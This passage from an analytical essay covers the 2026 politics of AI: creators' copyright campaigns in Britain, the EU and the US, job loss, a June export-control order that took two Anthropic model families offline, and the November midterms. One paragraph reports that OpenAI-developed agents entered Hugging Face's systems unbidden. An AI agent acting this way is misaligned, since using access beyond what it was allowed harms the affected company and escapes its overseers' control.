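Luccioni and LaCroix think much of the hostility to AI resembles a moral panic, in which public outrage at a person or group far exceeds the harm they do. In sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures condemn the culprits, experts offer remedies, and governments pass measures that outlast the scare. The culprits usually belong to a marginal group.

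They argue that the AI panic reverses this model. The people who warn loudest about catastrophe include the heads of the companies building AI, and they blame an imagined all-powerful machine. Warning that a product could end civilisation also advertises its power. Meanwhile the public pays less attention to who owns the data, who uses the electricity and who loses work. Luccioni and LaCroix count copyright lawsuits among the responses to real, material harm, so on their view the artists' campaign was not a panic.

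That distinction seems right. Illustrators objected to particular companies copying particular pictures, and the fall in orders and attention can be measured. Accusations of AI use within Reddit art communities fit Cohen's account much better, because they grew more hostile even though few posts were involved.

The wider claim, that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, fits 2026 less well. The largest organised opposition was to data centres, over electricity, water and land, the concrete issues Luccioni and LaCroix want people to discuss. AI companies also do not reliably gain from alarm. The US government cited security when it forced Anthropic to take its best models offline in June, and an industry-funded campaign network argues that regulation would help big companies at the expense of small ones.

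Some of their evidence about what AI can do is also old. They cite an experiment in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools, but METR ran it with tools from early 2025, and its newer estimate suggests a speedup.

Luccioni and LaCroix make a stronger argument about responsibility. In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. The two object that people discussed this as rogue software behaving strangely, when it was a security failure for which a company should answer. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can be at fault for an agent that did something nobody asked it to do. The incident is still evidence that agents do such things.

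### What creators won from legislators

Creators' clearest victory was a defensive one in Britain. Between December 2024 and February 2025, the government consulted on four options: leaving copyright law alone, requiring developers to license everything they train on, letting them train on anything, or letting them train on works unless the owner objected. It preferred the last, an opt-out system like the one DeviantArt members had rejected.

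Musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John campaigned against the UK government's plan for a broad copyright exception with an opt-out. The House of Lords and the House of Commons argued over the plan while passing a data bill, and compromised by requiring the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). In its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government wrote that the plan was no longer its preferred way forward.

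Ministers had received 11,520 responses, and only 3 percent of respondents backed the opt-out, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). Many responses repeated campaigners' template letters, so the figure better measures how well creators had organised than what the public thought. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the plan because other countries would still have had looser rules, so ministers had few allies.

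Creators did not get a new right. The government put off any reform until it had more evidence, declined to intervene in licensing, and proposed voluntary best practice on disclosing training data. Phelan's petition to Parliament, *Protect creators' rights*, asked for a legal duty to disclose training data in enough detail for creators to find out whether a developer had used their work. It had gathered 10,463 signatures, far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate, and the government replied in August by pointing to its review of best practice.

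In October the chair of the Commons culture committee wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when a consultation on digital replicas that had been due that summer would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

The victory is also limited. The government expects most training to happen in the countries with the loosest rules, and the High Court's ruling in the Getty case lets companies sell the resulting models in Britain. Campaigners may have to repeat their work in other countries. A leaked plan showed that Australia was considering a similar opt-out in October 2026, according to International Business Times UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

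The European Union went further on disclosure. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. According to the British report, the EU's transparency rules are in effect and already under review. An illustrator may learn from a summary that a developer scraped ArtStation, but not whether it took her pictures. The EU still lets developers train on public work unless the owner has objected.

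In the United States, creators had not won a federal law on AI training by late 2026, more than three years after Karla Ortiz testified to the Senate. Some states have introduced disclosure rules. Congress almost unanimously defeated a proposal to stop states from regulating AI, but President Trump then challenged state rules by executive order, according to Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach*.

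One reply to Barnett in 2022 had listed four things that artists would probably campaign for:

| Expected demand | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No copyright in AI-generated pictures | already the position in the US for purely AI-generated work; the British government proposes to end the protection it has given since 1988 |
| Training only with the owner's consent | no new law; Britain dropped its opt-out plan and the EU kept its opt-out |
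| Labels on AI content | the EU has required AI providers to mark it since August 2026; Britain planned a taskforce |
| Websites that show AI pictures less prominently | pixiv has separate rankings and ArtStation has a filter |

The commenter had guessed well, but Barnett was right that none of these measures limits what an AI system can do. The commenter thought labels might help a little with safety, and creators have got more from a legislature on labels than on any other demand. Even labeling is incomplete, because OpenAI and Anthropic give their tools for detecting the marks only to approved groups such as researchers, regulators and the media.

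### Where the comparison with artists breaks down

Artists had some advantages that made bargaining possible. They already owned a legal right, they could see the harm and identify who had suffered it, and money could repair much of it later. Other harms from AI only partly share these features.

| Harm | Existing right | Visible | Known victims | Money can repair it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on artists' pictures | copyright | yes, where the training data is public | yes | mostly |
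| Job loss | seldom, without a contract | partly | only people who were dismissed | partly, if someone has to pay |
| Autonomous agents | ordinary liability law | often only to the company | usually | often, but not for deaths |
| Cyber-attacks | against the attacker | often late | usually | for stolen money, but not for lost lives |

**Job loss.** Employees can't claim ownership of their jobs as illustrators can of their pictures. Screenwriters and actors won protections through union contracts instead, but most workers don't have such contracts. It is also hard to tell how much harm AI has caused. Luccioni and LaCroix report that American employers cited AI for more than 100,000 job cuts in 2026, but a company can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Companies can also save on staff by hiring fewer young people, and someone who was never hired has no dismissal to point to in court.

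Compensation is possible in principle. Suppose AI allows a company to dismiss 20 people who each earn $50,000 a year, and raises its yearly profit by $1.5 million. The company could keep paying all 20, at a cost of $1 million a year, and still gain $500,000. Economists call such a change a Kaldor-Hicks improvement because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. A participant in the discussion of Barnett's post agreed that the winners should, but saw no way to write a fair law that people wouldn't abuse.

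Employees may also lose bargaining power over time. A commenter on Miller's essay pointed out that once AI does the work, a strike costs the employer nothing. Workers would then have to bargain before AI could replace them, when many don't yet believe it will.

**Autonomous agents.** People harmed by agents have legal grounds to sue, as artists did under copyright. A company whose systems an agent has entered can sue the agent's developer, and families have brought wrongful-death suits against OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT. The difficulty is getting evidence. Andersen could search for her pictures because LAION had published its links, but the record of what an agent did may be on the developer's own servers. As with training data, outsiders can check only what a company chooses or is forced to reveal.

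**Cyber-attacks.** If criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital has a legal claim against people it probably can't find. It may never learn which model they used, or that they used one at all. If they ran the model on their own computers, no company can withdraw it, just as Stability AI couldn't recall Stable Diffusion once people had downloaded it.

Delay matters more with more capable AI than it did for artists, because a court can still award damages for a copied picture even after a slow lawsuit. Damages cannot make up for the deaths of patients during an attack, and a catastrophe might leave no working courts to award them. Governments that want to prevent such harms have to act on forecasts, before anyone is hurt.

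### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

In 2026 the US government did act early. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced model families, Mythos and Fable. The order covered foreigners anywhere, including Anthropic employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), which calls the step unprecedented. Export controls normally restrict the sale of goods such as weapons and advanced chips. Anthropic responded by disabling Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

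The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return the next day, 19 days after the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

OpenAI went through something similar without a formal order. On 26 June it confirmed that it would release GPT-5.6 first to a small group the government had vetted, but said this should not become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

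This resembles the image platforms' sequence of a ban, some talks and then a return on conditions, but it moved faster and differed in two ways. The Commerce Department could take a model away from everyone, while Shutterstock and Getty banned pictures only from their own sites, so an uploader could go elsewhere. The people affected also had no chance to protest and win a concession, as DeviantArt's members did in under 12 hours.

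Very few people took part in the decision. S&P Global (2026) reported that an official told Congress that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. The government had not published it, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The talks were between the government and one company. Foreign customers lost access without a hearing, as did American customers, whom the order did not cover.

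The rules that followed are no easier to interpret. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most capable models and, according to Just Security, expressly created no mandatory licensing. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and kept it secret (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether developers could share their models with other governments. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes the result as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies.

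Secrecy makes it hard to judge the government's motives. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary and suggests that officials may have been punishing Anthropic, which had insisted on limits to military use of its models. The government may equally have had good intelligence about a security risk. Artists who disliked Getty's ban or ArtStation's tag could at least read the rule and argue against it in public.

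### The November midterms

In November, Democrats won large majorities in both houses of Congress, but how much AI contributed is disputed. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories partly to anxiety about AI. Gage cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Polls like this tend to exaggerate an issue's importance, because people readily agree that an issue matters when someone names it.

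Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, interprets the result as a mandate for regulation. She has a stake in that interpretation because she is a Democratic member of Congress and a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most capable AI models.

The evidence from campaign spending is mixed. By Gage's count, political groups focused on AI spent $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from the side that opposes most regulation and $44.4 million from groups that want more. Two of the groups that want more regulation tried to defeat 11 candidates, and all 11 lost. Some would probably have lost anyway in such a one-sided year, and a group can choose weak opponents.

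The local ballot measures are better evidence because each was about data centres and little else. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 measures in ten states went against the industry. The residents were in a stronger position than the artists had been, because they already had legal power over land, they could see the site, and the developer still needed their permission. By contrast, Stability AI had finished copying images before most illustrators knew that LAION existed.

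The alliance that Barnett warned against has partly formed. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen 2026) describes a backlash that includes people from both the left and the right. Gage lists AI safety campaigners and AI populists as separate factions, but both spent money against the industry in 2026. None of Gage's six factions is a creators' lobby. Artists were among the first to organise against generative AI, but by 2026 larger groups with broader complaints were leading the opposition.

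Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with safety standards, compulsory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. Democrats may have 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most bills require, as well as President Trump's signature. Hashim also lists data-centre halts and strict liability for developers as possibilities, but not payment or consent for the people whose work trained the models.
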